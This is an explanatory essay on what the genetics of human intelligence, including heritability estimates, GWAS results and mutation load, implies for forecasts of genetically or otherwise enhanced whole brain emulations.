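# What the genetics of human intelligence implies for forecasts of enhanced brain emulations

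## Background: brain emulation, intelligence tests and the genetics of traits

People differ in intelligence partly because of thousands of small differences in their DNA, each of which changes a test score very slightly. Nobody carries the better version of all of them. Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence infer that if someone could edit the design of a mind, they could raise its intelligence far beyond that of any human who has lived. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014), a set of lecture notes by a physicist, gives the genetic half of the argument. Fellow scientists thought John von Neumann had the quickest mind they had met. Hsu thinks that variants already present in the human population could combine to produce someone as far above von Neumann as he was above an ordinary person.

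Hsu was writing about genomes. The argument reaches AI through a second idea, the emulated brain.

### Copying a brain and improving the copy

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's workings from a detailed scan, closely enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that set much of the field's vocabulary, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely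 make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either have the memory or lack it.

No one has emulated a human brain. By 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams of several adult fruit-fly brains, but nobody had recorded the individual impulses of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the question of which biological details a faithful copy needs as open. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, doubts that a wiring diagram alone would reproduce a mind.

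If an emulation did run, it could gain large advantages over its original without any change in how it thinks, and without anyone knowing why one person is cleverer than another. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that an emulation on hardware twice as fast as a brain would live through two seconds for each second of ours, and even a 10% speed advantage would give it more than an extra month of thinking every year. An emulation could also be copied, which would require only the hardware to run the copy, whereas a new human worker takes two or three decades to raise.

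An enhanced emulation is one that someone has altered to think better, so that it can solve problems the original could not have solved however long it worked on them. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that copying a brain takes little understanding of the whole. The builders need a database of the parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, and intelligence should then emerge without anyone knowing how. Those builders would have a working mind but would not know which part to adjust to improve it. Sotala therefore expects self-modification to be harder for emulations than for AI systems that engineers designed to be easy to modify, though an emulation could try changes on thousands of copies of itself and delete the failures. Sotala also mentions that an emulation might alter its simulated neurons to mimic the effects of genetic engineering. This makes the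 genetics of intelligence relevant to the forecast, as a possible list of improvements that have already been tested in nature.

### What an IQ score measures

Psychologists measure intelligence with tests of vocabulary, digit recall, number problems and abstract patterns. People who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904, and John Carroll later found the same pattern in every one of more than 400 sets of test data, according to Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. The correlations are modest, averaging about 0.30 between diverse tests according to *Pathfinder*, a paper that introduces a game-like intelligence test. But a general factor derived from them, called general cognitive ability or *g*, accounts for about 40% of the differences in scores. The rest reflects narrower abilities such as memory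 or processing speed, skills specific to single tests, and measurement error.

The statistical evidence for *g* is very strong. Two different test batteries rank people in much the same order, and scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. Nobody knows what causes *g*. It summarises how abilities correlate across people, and may not correspond to any single component of a brain that an engineer could find in a scan and strengthen.

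An IQ score estimates *g*. Test publishers give a test to a large reference sample, then scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD) is 15 points. The SD measures how widely scores spread around the average. On a bell curve, about 68% of people lie within one SD of the average and about 95% within two. A score of 130 is therefore two SDs above the reference group's average, in roughly the top 2%.

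IQ has no true zero, so a score of 130 does not mean 30% more intelligence than a score of 100. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts IQ points with inches and grams, which do have a true zero, so that twice the number is twice the quantity. Haier adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, argue that a ruler can confirm that the step from 65 to 80 centimetres is the same length as the step from 100 to 115, but that no comparable check exists for IQ, because a standard deviation describes how spread out a group's scores are and is not a fixed amount of ability. They conclude that IQ scores are ordinal at best, meaning that they only rank people.

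Ranking people by IQ is enough for everyday purposes. Childhood scores predict school results well, and higher scores remain meaningful well into the upper tail. Hsu cites a long-running study of gifted children in which those who scored at the level of one in 10,000 later earned more doctorates and patents than others within the top 1%. Much farther out, there are no people to rank. On a perfect bell curve, about one person in 3.5 million scores above 175, which is five SDs above the average. Only one in roughly 780 billion would score above 205, or seven SDs, and that is several times the number of humans who have ever lived. A claim that some edited mind would stand 30 SDs above the average may be correct arithmetic about genes, but no test results connect that number to what the mind could do.

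Speed would also make an emulation's IQ score hard to interpret. IQ batteries often include timed tasks, and an emulation running at ten times human speed would beat everyone on those tasks even if it thought no better than the person it was copied from.

### How small effects add up to a bell curve

An allele is one of the alternative versions of the DNA at a given site. People inherit two copies of most sites, one from each parent, so a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of any particular allele. The additive model of a trait *y* multiplies each count by that allele's effect and adds up the results:

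*y* = sum of (allele count × effect) + environment

"Environment" here covers everything not in the sum, including illness, schooling, chance events in development and measurement error. The model goes back to Ronald Fisher. *Genetics for population and public health* (Hopper, 2017) recounts how he reconciled Mendel's inheritance of distinct types with the smooth variation of traits such as height.

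An invented population with ten variants shows how the reconciliation works. Suppose that half of all copies at each site are the favourable allele, each favourable copy adds 5 IQ points, and the sites are independent. Each person then has 20 copies, and the number of favourable ones is distributed like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. The average is 10, which corresponds to an IQ of 100 before environmental effects.

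| Favourable copies (of 20) | Score from genes alone | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 17.6% |
| 12 | 110 | 12.0% |
| 15 | 125 | 1.5% |
| 18 | 140 | 1 in about 5,500 |
| 20 | 150 | 1 in about 1,050,000 |

Counts near 10 are common because many combinations produce them, while only one produces 20 out of 20. The genetic scores therefore form a bell curve in steps of 5 points. If the environment scatters people around their genetic scores with an SD of 10 points, the steps blur into a smooth curve. To get the curve's SD, we add the variances (squared SDs) and take the square root. Genes contribute a variance of 125 (20 copies × ¼ × 5²) and the environment contributes 100. The total is 225, so the SD is 15, the same as for IQ.

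Hsu also includes interaction terms in the equation, for cases where the effect of one variant depends on another (epistasis) or the second copy of an allele adds less than the first. Hsu argues that these terms account for little of the variation among living people. That claim covers only genotypes that actually occur, and no living person has every favourable allele at thousands of sites.

### Heritability

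Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. In the invented population it is 125 divided by 225, or 56%. *Heritability in the genomics era* (Visscher, Hill and Wray, 2008) describes the version that breeders and geneticists use most, which counts only additive genetic variance in the numerator. A broader version also counts interactions between gene variants. Published estimates for intelligence range from about a fifth to over two thirds, depending on the method and the participants' ages.

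Heritability describes differences between people. A heritability of 80% for height does not mean that 80% of one person's height comes from genes and 20% from diet, as *From observational to dynamic genetics* explains. Heritability also doesn't measure how much a trait depends on genes. *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* gives the example of fingers. Genes build the hand, but many of the differences in how many fingers people have come from accidents with machines. Likewise, a gene that every human brain needs adds nothing to the heritability of intelligence if everyone has it in the same form.

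Heritability also changes with circumstances. If the environmental SD in the invented population doubled to 20 points, heritability would fall from 56% to 24%, even though every allele still had the same effect. *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* reports that the heritability of IQ in young children is higher where environments vary less. A highly heritable trait can also change a lot when conditions change for everybody. Average height in Europe rose by almost 2 SDs over about a century as nutrition and hygiene improved, and raw scores on some intelligence tests rose by a similar amount.

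For forecasting enhancement, the most important limitation of heritability is that it does not show how far a trait could go. With ten variants, the best possible genotype scores 150, which is 50 points above the average. If they are replaced with 1,000 variants worth half a point per copy, the genetic variance is still 125 and heritability is still 56%, but the best possible genotype is in theory 500 points above the average.

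### Three candidate genetic architectures

A trait's genetic architecture is how many variants affect it, how common they are, how large their effects are and whether those effects add together. Three possible architectures matter for intelligence, and each would require a different approach to improving a mind.

One is a very large number of common variants, each with a tiny effect. "Common" usually means that the less frequent allele makes up at least 1% of the copies in a population. There is strong evidence that such variants contribute. Deary and colleagues review three studies from 2018, each of which had more than 200,000 participants and found well over 100 relevant regions of the genome. The largest effect they know of from a single common variant comes from a version of the gene *APOE*, which accounts for only about 1% of the variance in older people's scores. If this architecture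 dominates, improvement requires learning which allele is better at each of thousands of sites and then picking it.

Another possibility is mutation load. Everyone carries a different set of rare, slightly harmful mutations, which persist because new ones arrive about as fast as natural selection removes the old. On this account, cleverer people have less of this damage. Enhancement would then mean replacing rare alleles with the versions most people have, without needing to know what each correction does. Hsu's model is similar. It has about 10,000 sites where the less frequent allele mostly lowers ability. The average person carries about 1,000 of these alleles, and someone three SDs above average carries about 900. But Hsu puts their typical frequency at 10 to 20%, which makes them common by the 1% standard. The estimate is also shaky, because it rests on a signal of roughly 40 DNA differences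 per SD in data where the noise was 50 to 100.

Alternatively, a few rare variants may have large effects, such as a mutation that disables one copy of a gene the developing brain needs. Such a variant can matter greatly to a family but explain very little of the variation in a population. Suppose it lowers its carriers' IQ by 15 points and one person in 1,000 has it. It then accounts for 0.1% of the variance in IQ, about the same as a common variant (with both alleles equally frequent) that changes IQ by two thirds of a point per copy. Repairing the rare variant would raise carriers to the IQ they would otherwise have had, but would do nothing for the other 999 people in 1,000.

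These architectures can coexist, since the effects of all three kinds of variant can add together in the same person. One person might have an unusually favorable set of common alleles, an average load of slightly harmful mutations and a single badly damaged gene. Whether a forecast is optimistic or modest depends on how much each kind of variant contributes, and in whom. An already brilliant volunteer for brain scanning would probably have few large genetic defects to repair, so most of any genetic gain would have to come from variants with small effects.

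## Setting out the forecasts and the genetic premises they need

Most forecasts about enhanced emulations rest on claims about software, while most forecasts about genetically enhanced intelligence concern children whose genomes parents or doctors have selected or edited. The genetic evidence bears on emulations only if several further claims are true, and few writers have spelled those out. Readers can easily think the evidence supports both kinds of forecast, because both appear in the same lists of routes to superintelligence.

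### Forecasts that rest on software

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society in which emulations, or "ems", have taken over most jobs. He assumes that people can copy ems and run them at different speeds, but that nobody will understand brains well enough to reorganise them usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks". His ems are very able mainly because employers choose whom to copy. He writes in the *Introduction* that competition leaves most ems as copies of the thousand people best suited to em jobs, with the ability and drive of Olympic medallists, billionaires or heads of state. Almost all ems stay near the range of human variation.

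His reason for expecting so little modification goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), which compared uploading (an older word for emulation) to porting a program to a new computer. A programmer can do that without understanding the program, as long as she knows the language it is in. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2016) compared modifying the brain to extracting a general-purpose financial program from dozens of tangled, decades-old ones, given only their machine code and not their source code. He thought both would be very hard. Rafal Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and organise themselves from a small number of principles, so an engineer need only learn the principles. Hanson answered that nobody knows whether the brain is more modular than ordinary software, or whether a few principles would work without masses of accompanying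 detail. Neither of them appealed to the genetics of intelligence.

In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Peter McCluskey reads Hanson as allowing fairly quick tweaks that at most double IQ before returns diminish. Hanson's abstract for the chapter *Variations* is consistent with diminishing returns. He expects the set of workable tweaks to grow slowly after an initial burst of exploration, and perhaps to add little value.

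The doubling is harder to interpret because IQ has no true zero, so the size of the gain depends on the starting point. Going from 100 to 200 is a gain of 6.7 SDs. An em copied from someone with an IQ of 150 would go to 300, which is more than 13 SDs above the average and far beyond any human. McCluskey presumably meant the phrase loosely, since he calls the enhancements moderate.

A more ambitious proposal is to improve uploads by trial and error, without understanding how the brain works. Researchers would make many copies of an upload, change each one slightly, test them, copy the best performers and repeat. Proponents think this could start an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of smarter uploads is better at improving the next. They concede that most changes to a brain would make it worse, so the process would produce many psychologically broken copies. They also worry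 that selecting for intelligence without understanding the brain could distort the upload's values. Sceptics object that brains are too fragile for random changes to help. Defenders point to people who still function after surgeons have removed a whole hemisphere, which shows that a brain can survive a drastic change but not that random changes would improve one.

McCluskey applies a similar process to apes in *Uploaded Bonobos* (2015). He imagines an uploaded bonobo reaching human-level cognitive ability in one to ten years, a range he chose mainly to illustrate a risk. He gives at least a 20% chance that it would then keep improving at least as fast as a human who uploaded later. The gains would come from faster hardware and software, social pressures like those that raised human test scores over the twentieth century, and what he calls selective breeding, which means making many copies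 of the smartest ems, with small changes to some of them. His main evidence against this scenario is the modest correlation between IQ and brain size. A bonobo's brain is much smaller than a human's, and it may be hard to add many neurons to an existing mind.

These proposals involve varying and copying a software model of an adult brain, which need not contain a genome, even though words such as "evolutionary" and "breeding" make them sound genetic. Trial and error on uploads could work even if everyone had identical DNA. Comparisons among living people also provide little information about the gap between bonobos and people, because that is a difference between species.

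### Forecasts that rest on the genome

In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, a Nautilus article for general readers, Hsu goes far beyond McCluskey's doubling. He estimates that perhaps 10,000 variants affect cognitive ability, and that a person with the better version of every one would be roughly 100 SDs above average, with an IQ of more than 1,000. He adds that IQ scores may have no meaning in that range.

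Hsu defends the forecast's assumptions, arguing that a single number, *g*, can usefully summarise mental ability, that *g* is strongly heritable, and that it results from many small effects that add up. As a precedent for such a large change, he cites crops and farm animals, some of which breeders have shifted by as much as 30 standard deviations. His article is about people with edited genomes and does not discuss emulation.

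He also imagines that such a person could have abilities such as nearly perfect recall, visualising shapes in higher dimensions and following several trains of thought at once. The sum does not imply these abilities, because geneticists find the variants by comparing the scores of ordinary people. At best, the sum predicts more of whatever makes some of those people score higher than others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes genetic enhancement among several routes to superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One method is iterated embryo selection, in which a clinic would sequence a batch of embryos, pick those with the best genetic scores, grow eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine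 these into new embryos and repeat the process. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains that this fits several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up, and could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

Carl Shulman first described the current form of the method in 2009. He and Bostrom also wrote a paper on embryo selection for cognitive enhancement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, announced it in a post, *New Paper* (2013). In the abstract, they treat human capital as a major input to scientific progress, which would make even modest cognitive gains valuable if enough people had them.

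Bostrom's other method is genetic "spell-checking", or removing the harmful mutations that everyone carries. Unlike embryo selection, it would not require knowing how much each variant raises or lowers intelligence. Bostrom treats whole brain emulation as a separate route from both.

Spell-checking would achieve most if mutation load explained most of the differences between people. In a 2012 blog post, *More thoughts on genetic load*, Gregory Cochran, a physicist turned geneticist, argued that it does. He reasoned that a mutation that kills every carrier before they have children disappears at once, while natural selection takes far longer to remove one that lowers fitness, or reproductive success, by 1%. If both arise equally often, the mild one will be about 100 times as frequent. People therefore carry many slightly harmful mutations, most inherited from distant ancestors, and the number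 per person follows a bell curve.

Cochran proposes that this variation in the number of mutations causes most differences in IQ within the normal range, because having more small faults interferes with a system as complex as the brain. Each mutation is rare, so he expected searches for individual intelligence variants to miss them, and when he wrote, such searches had found nothing. The much larger studies of 2018 found well over 100 regions linked to intelligence, so common variants clearly contribute, though that alone does not rule out a large role for rare ones.

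The post suggests a cause of existing differences and doesn't propose enhancement or emulation. Cochran also speculates that many great scientists had a low mutation load but also some fairly harmful new mutations, which focused a powerful mind on a subject of no use for survival or reproduction. If he is right, correcting every rare mutation in such a person might remove part of what made them a great scientist.

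In an article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Spell-checking the genome to remove burden of bad genetic mutations*, the economist James Miller suggests that eliminating mutation load might offer a shortcut to the Singularity, the point at which intelligence far beyond ours transforms civilisation. He writes that radical enhancement "might become child's play" if load proves to be a leading cause of differences in intelligence, but he admits that nobody yet adequately understands why people differ so much. *Singularity rising* (Miller, 2012) presents genetic manipulation and whole brain emulation as distinct pathways.

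Genetic enhancement still has committed advocates. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI working on how to stop AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that nobody alive is clever enough to solve the problem. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he proposes creating many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, chiefly by choosing or editing genomes before birth. He overstates the evidence when he writes that genetic variation explains more than 7 of every 10 IQ points. That treats heritability as a share of a person's score, and 70% is towards the top of the published range of estimates.

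Benson-Tilsen distinguishes methods that "copy nature's work" from methods that people must "figure out" for themselves. Genomic methods copy nature because they look for variants associated with high ability in existing people. He puts emulation in the second group because someone would have to discover what makes an emulated brain smarter. In his view, researchers can use genetic data to identify genomes that tend to produce abler brains, but the data isn't in a form that an engineer could use to build one. So although he strongly believes in genetic enhancement, he does not think the evidence for it carries over directly to software.

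### Joining the genome to the emulation

None of these writers argues the whole way from human genetics to a far smarter emulation. To join the two, an engineer might alter an emulation's simulated neurons to mimic the effects of favourable gene variants. If that worked, it would answer Hanson's main objection. He expects few tweaks because nobody will know which changes to a brain would help, whereas a genetic study offers a list of differences that go with higher ability in healthy, living people. Someone who wanted to make this argument as strong as possible would need six premises:

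1. Much of the variation in intelligence between people is genetic.
2. Favourable variants are numerous, and even very able people lack many of them.
3. The variants cause the differences associated with them, and their effects add up.
4. The sum still holds for combinations far better than any living person has.
5. An emulation can reproduce the gain.
6. The gain arrives soon enough to matter.

If all six are true, someone could raise an emulation far above the human range in time to affect what happens next.

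Premise 1 makes it reasonable to look for improvements in the genome, but the size of the possible gain depends on premise 2. In a version based on mutation load, the favourable variant is usually the one that most people already have, but each person's genome contains many faults.

Premise 2 also raises the question of why, if so many variants would make people cleverer, natural selection has not already spread them to everyone. Under what Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law, a change that raises intelligence must either have some other disadvantage or have been out of evolution's reach. He sees several ways round this. Natural selection can reduce mutation load only so far, and some old disadvantages, such as a brain that uses more energy, hardly matter to people with plenty of food. They would matter even less to an emulation, which has no body to feed, though its computing power would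 still cost money.

Premise 3 contains two claims that can fail separately: that the variants cause differences in intelligence, and that their effects add up. A variant that does nothing in the brain could still go with higher test scores if it happened to be more common in families that read to their children, and copying it into an embryo or an emulation would then achieve nothing. Two variants that are real causes could each help on their own by making the same process more active, but together push it too far, so their effects would not add up. Spell-checking needs a weaker version of the premise, because nobody has to estimate the size of each effect. It is enough that the rare mutations do harm on balance and that repairing them all together works.

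The larger the predicted gain, the more a forecast depends on premise 4. Probably nobody has ever reached even Benson-Tilsen's target of seven SDs. Hsu's figure of 100 SDs is so far outside all experience that it depends on the premise far more.

People could try to satisfy premise 5 in two ways, one of which is to edit the copy. Genes build a brain over many years, but the scan records the finished brain, so the engineer would have to know what a variant changes in an adult brain and then make that change in the model. Bostrom, in a passage collected in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, writes that the brain's functioning depends on a "delicate orchestration of many factors", especially while the embryo develops. He was warning against expecting too much from simply adding a substance to the brain, but the same dependence makes it hard to add, after the brain has formed, a gain that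 normally arises during development.

Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that editing the brain cells of living adults could raise intelligence by at most two or three SDs. His reasons are that periods of easy learning have passed, many genes are no longer active, damage has built up and many cells would not receive the edit. Emulation would remove the last problem, because an engineer could edit every simulated cell. But the scan used to make the emulation would still copy the effects of a missed learning period.

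The other way is to produce a genetically enhanced child, wait for the child to grow up and then scan the adult's brain. A faithful emulation would share that person's higher ability, so nobody would have to work out how the genetic variants act. This route would add a delay of about two decades after the reproductive technology works, which makes premise 6 harder to satisfy.

Premise 6 concerns what else could happen first. Emulations might gain so much from speed and copying that a later rise in intelligence would change little, or AI built by other means might overtake them. Hanson assumed that such AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when the first ems arrived. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, and that assumption now looks wrong.

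A partial failure of one premise can shrink the whole gain. In the invented population, 1,000 variants are each worth half an IQ point per copy, and a volunteer with an IQ of 145 has 90 more favourable copies than average. She lacks 910 of the 2,000 possible copies, so supplying them all should add 455 points. If only half of each estimated effect is causal, the gain falls to about 228 points. If an edited adult emulation can reproduce only a tenth of that smaller gain, about 23 points remain, and the emulation would have an IQ of about 168, which is exceptional but within the human range.

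### Which forecast needs which premise

In the table, "no" means a forecast could be right even if the premise were false. The last two rows list the two ways of combining genetics with emulation.

| Forecast | 1. Variation is genetic | 2. Many favourable variants | 3. Causal and additive | 4. Holds beyond observed range | 5. Works in an emulation | 6. Soon enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson: limited tweaks | No | No | No | No | No | No |
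| Evolutionary search over uploads | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| McCluskey: uploaded bonobos | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hsu: best possible genome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, very far | No | No |
| Bostrom: iterated embryo selection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Miller: removing mutation load | Yes | Yes, as faults to repair | Yes, without exact sizes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benson-Tilsen: genomes chosen before birth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a short way | No | Yes |
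| Editing an adult's emulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scanning a genetically enhanced adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only a faithful scan | Yes, after a childhood |

Negative findings from genetics would therefore weaken only some of these forecasts. If most of the measured effects turned out not to be causal, Hsu's number would fall sharply, but an evolutionary search over uploads would be no less likely to work, because it does not rely on a list of variants. If a clinic used embryo selection to produce children of far above average intelligence, that would be strong evidence for the first three premises, and perhaps for the fourth, but it would not show that anyone could make the same improvement to a scanned adult.

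Hanson's forecast needs none of the premises, but it would be in doubt if all of them held. His prediction that tweaks will be limited depends on people not knowing which changes to a brain would help. They would know this if they had a long list of genetic variants with known effects and engineers could translate those variants into changes to an adult brain.

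## Measuring what common variants contribute

Existing data can test whether much of the variation in intelligence is genetic, whether favourable variants are numerous, and whether they cause the differences associated with them. These are the first two premises of the argument and half of the third. Some studies infer the influence of genes from the resemblance between relatives, while others measure the variants directly. For intelligence, studies of relatives usually give a heritability of 0.6 to 0.8, but common variants account for only about 0.2. A forecaster can hope that bigger studies will find the missing part if it lies in DNA that nobody has measured, but not if it comes from errors in the estimates.

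### Estimates from relatives

Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins have more similar test scores, the extra similarity should therefore come from the extra half of their DNA, and doubling it gives the heritability:

heritability = 2 × (correlation of identical twins − correlation of fraternal twins)

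In a hypothetical example where test scores correlate at 0.80 between identical twins and 0.50 between fraternal twins, heritability is 0.60. The environment that twins share accounts for another 0.20 of the variance. Whatever makes identical twins differ, including test error, accounts for the remaining 0.20.

According to *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019), the most important assumption in twin studies is that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins. If similar treatment added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, the heritability estimate would rise by 0.10, because the formula doubles the difference between the two correlations. Interactions between variants also inflate the estimate, because identical twins share every combination of variants and fraternal twins share far fewer. Assortative mating, the tendency of people to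 have children with partners like themselves, lowers the estimate by making fraternal twins more alike genetically, which shrinks the difference between the correlations.

Sibling regression uses ordinary siblings instead of comparing two kinds of twins. Siblings share half of their variable DNA on average, but the share varies by chance from pair to pair, mostly between about 42% and 58%. Researchers measure each pair's share and test whether pairs who share more DNA also have more similar scores. Parents don't know the share and cannot treat their children accordingly, so this method needs a much weaker assumption about environments than twin comparisons do. But the shares differ so little that only very large samples give a precise answer.

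Both designs give estimates of 0.6 to 0.8, according to *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far of common variants and intelligence.

### Estimates from measured DNA

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) takes one variant at a time, counts how many copies of an allele each person carries, and fits a line:

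score = *β* × (allele count) + adjustments for age, sex and ancestry + everything else

The slope *β* is the average difference in score per copy of the variant. Researchers repeat this estimate for millions of variants, so some will appear associated with the score by chance. They therefore accept only associations that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so one variant that affects the score can make dozens of others appear associated with the score too. Researchers keep the variant with the strongest association in each cluster, called the lead variant. It marks a stretch of DNA that affects the score, but it may have no effect itself.

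Sample size determines how small an effect a GWAS can detect. For a variant whose two alleles are equally common, a study of 146,000 people can detect effects of roughly 0.3 IQ points per copy, and one of 455,000 people can detect effects of about 0.17 points. Smaller effects mostly can't be detected individually, but statisticians can still estimate what all the variants contribute together, which is called the SNP heritability.

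One way to estimate it, known as GREML, uses people who are not close relatives. Some pairs of strangers have slightly more similar genomes than others, and the method measures whether those pairs also have slightly more similar scores. Another, LD score regression, needs only the results of a GWAS. A variant that is correlated with many neighbours has more chances to pick up a real effect nearby. If thousands of small effects are scattered across the genome, such well-connected variants should show stronger associations on average:

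expected *χ²* = 1 + *Na* + (*Nh²* / *M*) × *ℓ*

Here *χ²* is the strength of a variant's association, *N* the number of people, *M* the number of variants and *ℓ* the variant's LD score, which measures how strongly the variant correlates with its neighbours. The slope gives the SNP heritability, *h²*. Differences in ancestry tend to strengthen all associations by a similar amount, whatever the LD score, so *a* captures most of their effect.

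Neither method shows which variants are responsible. Both can give estimates that are too low, because they miss rare variants that the common ones do not track, or too high, because they can include influences of family and ancestry that correlate with a person's DNA but are not caused by it.

### The largest study of common variants

Van den Berg and colleagues used UK Biobank, a database of health and genetic information on about half a million British volunteers. Its "fluid intelligence" test has only 13 or 14 questions on verbal and numerical reasoning and is rather unreliable. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.6. Scores on the test correlate at about 0.55 with general cognitive ability as measured by a fuller set of tests.

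Volunteers had taken the test on up to five occasions, and earlier studies used only some of these results. The team adjusted the scores for age and for differences between test versions, then averaged each person's results. This nearly doubled the sample compared with using only the first visit, and raised the number of lead variants from 92 to 390. Using each person's earliest score gave only 315 lead variants from a sample of similar size, presumably because averaging removes some of the noise.

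About 38% of the volunteers had never taken the test. Those who had taken it were better educated and less deprived than the rest, which can distort genetic results. The team therefore estimated, or imputed, the missing scores from other information about each person. An algorithm treated the data as a large table with gaps, found a limited number of patterns that explained the known entries, and used those patterns to fill the gaps.

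The researchers' first attempt used 154 variables and picked up too many non-cognitive influences, such as those that affect how far people go in school but have little to do with reasoning. They then kept only the 82 variables that were genetically closer to intelligence than to these non-cognitive influences. To check accuracy, they hid known scores and compared them with the algorithm's guesses. The correlation was 0.46, down from 0.52 with all 154 variables. They accepted this lower accuracy in order to measure intelligence more specifically.

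Finally, they added results from COGENT, a consortium of 24 other groups of participants. The table gives standard errors in brackets. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of an estimate, if the method's assumptions hold.

| Scores analysed | People | Lead variants | SNP heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit only | 146,467 | 92 | 0.23 (0.01) |
| Average of all measured scores | 283,418 | 390 | 0.22 (0.007) |
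| Measured and imputed scores | 455,402 | 550 | 0.16 (0.005) |
| The same, plus COGENT | 490,700 | 620 | 0.16 (0.005) |

The heritability estimate fell to 0.16 even as the number of discoveries rose. Van den Berg and colleagues think this is probably because imputation adds errors, which increase the variation in scores without adding genetic variation. The drop is therefore not a sign that earlier estimates overstated the role of genes.

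Imputation has a more serious drawback. If imputed and measured scores reflected the same genetic influences, the genetic correlation between them would be 1, but it was 0.74 (0.015). Part of the shortfall may come from the unusual group of people who took the test. The rest probably comes from influences such as social class that entered through the 82 variables. Some of the 160 lead variants that imputation added may therefore have more to do with schooling or income than with reasoning.

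However, genetic predictions built from the larger samples were more accurate in three separate groups whose members had taken cognitive tests, which suggests that most of the added signal is real. The team still warns against treating imputed scores as interchangeable with test results. The analysis covers only people of European ancestry.

### Separating direct effects from family background

An ordinary GWAS compares people from different families, so an allele can be associated with higher scores without causing them. One reason is population structure. If an allele is more common in a region with better schools, it will appear to raise scores. Researchers adjust for broad patterns of ancestry, but finer local differences can remain.

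Genetic nurture is another reason. A parent's alleles may make the parent more likely to read to a child, which helps the child even if the child does not inherit those alleles.

Assortative mating also exaggerates the effects measured in a GWAS. When clever people have children together over several generations, favourable alleles on different chromosomes end up in the same people, so the measured effect of each allele includes part of the effects of the others. According to *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025), the measured effect eventually equals the direct effect divided by (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two parents' direct genetic contributions to the trait. If *r* is 0.2, every measured effect is 25% too large.

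Inheritance provides a way to remove these influences. Each parent has two copies of a stretch of DNA and passes on one of them at random. The copy that the child does not receive is an ideal control, because it comes from the same parent, with the same ancestry and the same home. A family-based GWAS adds the parents' allele counts to the equation:

score = *δ* × (child's count) + *α*₁ × (father's count) + *α*₂ × (mother's count) + everything else

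The direct effect is *δ*, while *α*₁ and *α*₂ absorb family background, population structure and the effects of distant variants.

Suppose that in families where one parent has one copy of a rare allele, children average 101 if they inherit it and 100.5 if they don't, and that children in other families average 100. The direct effect is half a point. An ordinary GWAS would estimate the effect at about one point, because nearly all children without the allele come from the other families.

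Comparing siblings works similarly, because chance also determines which of them inherits an allele. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe et al., 2022) uses this design, which can give biased estimates if siblings influence one another.

Variants close together on a chromosome are inherited together, so even an estimate of a direct effect reflects a group of nearby variants and does not identify a single DNA letter to change. *Interpreting population and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* explains that in a sibling study, these nearby variants can make a variant's effect look too large or too small, depending on how the alleles are arranged in the parents. A direct effect can also work through a person's surroundings, as when a child who enjoys books reads more.

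Tan and colleagues combined family data from 16 groups of people of European ancestry. For cognitive performance, SNP heritability was 0.188 (0.027) when they counted only direct effects and 0.186 (0.016) when they used ordinary GWAS effects from the same data. For years of education, the corresponding estimates were 0.072 (0.008) and 0.143 (0.007). Counting only direct effects therefore removes about half of the apparent contribution of common variants to education but hardly changes their contribution to intelligence. A forecaster who treats variants linked to education as variants for intelligence would therefore be seriously mistaken.

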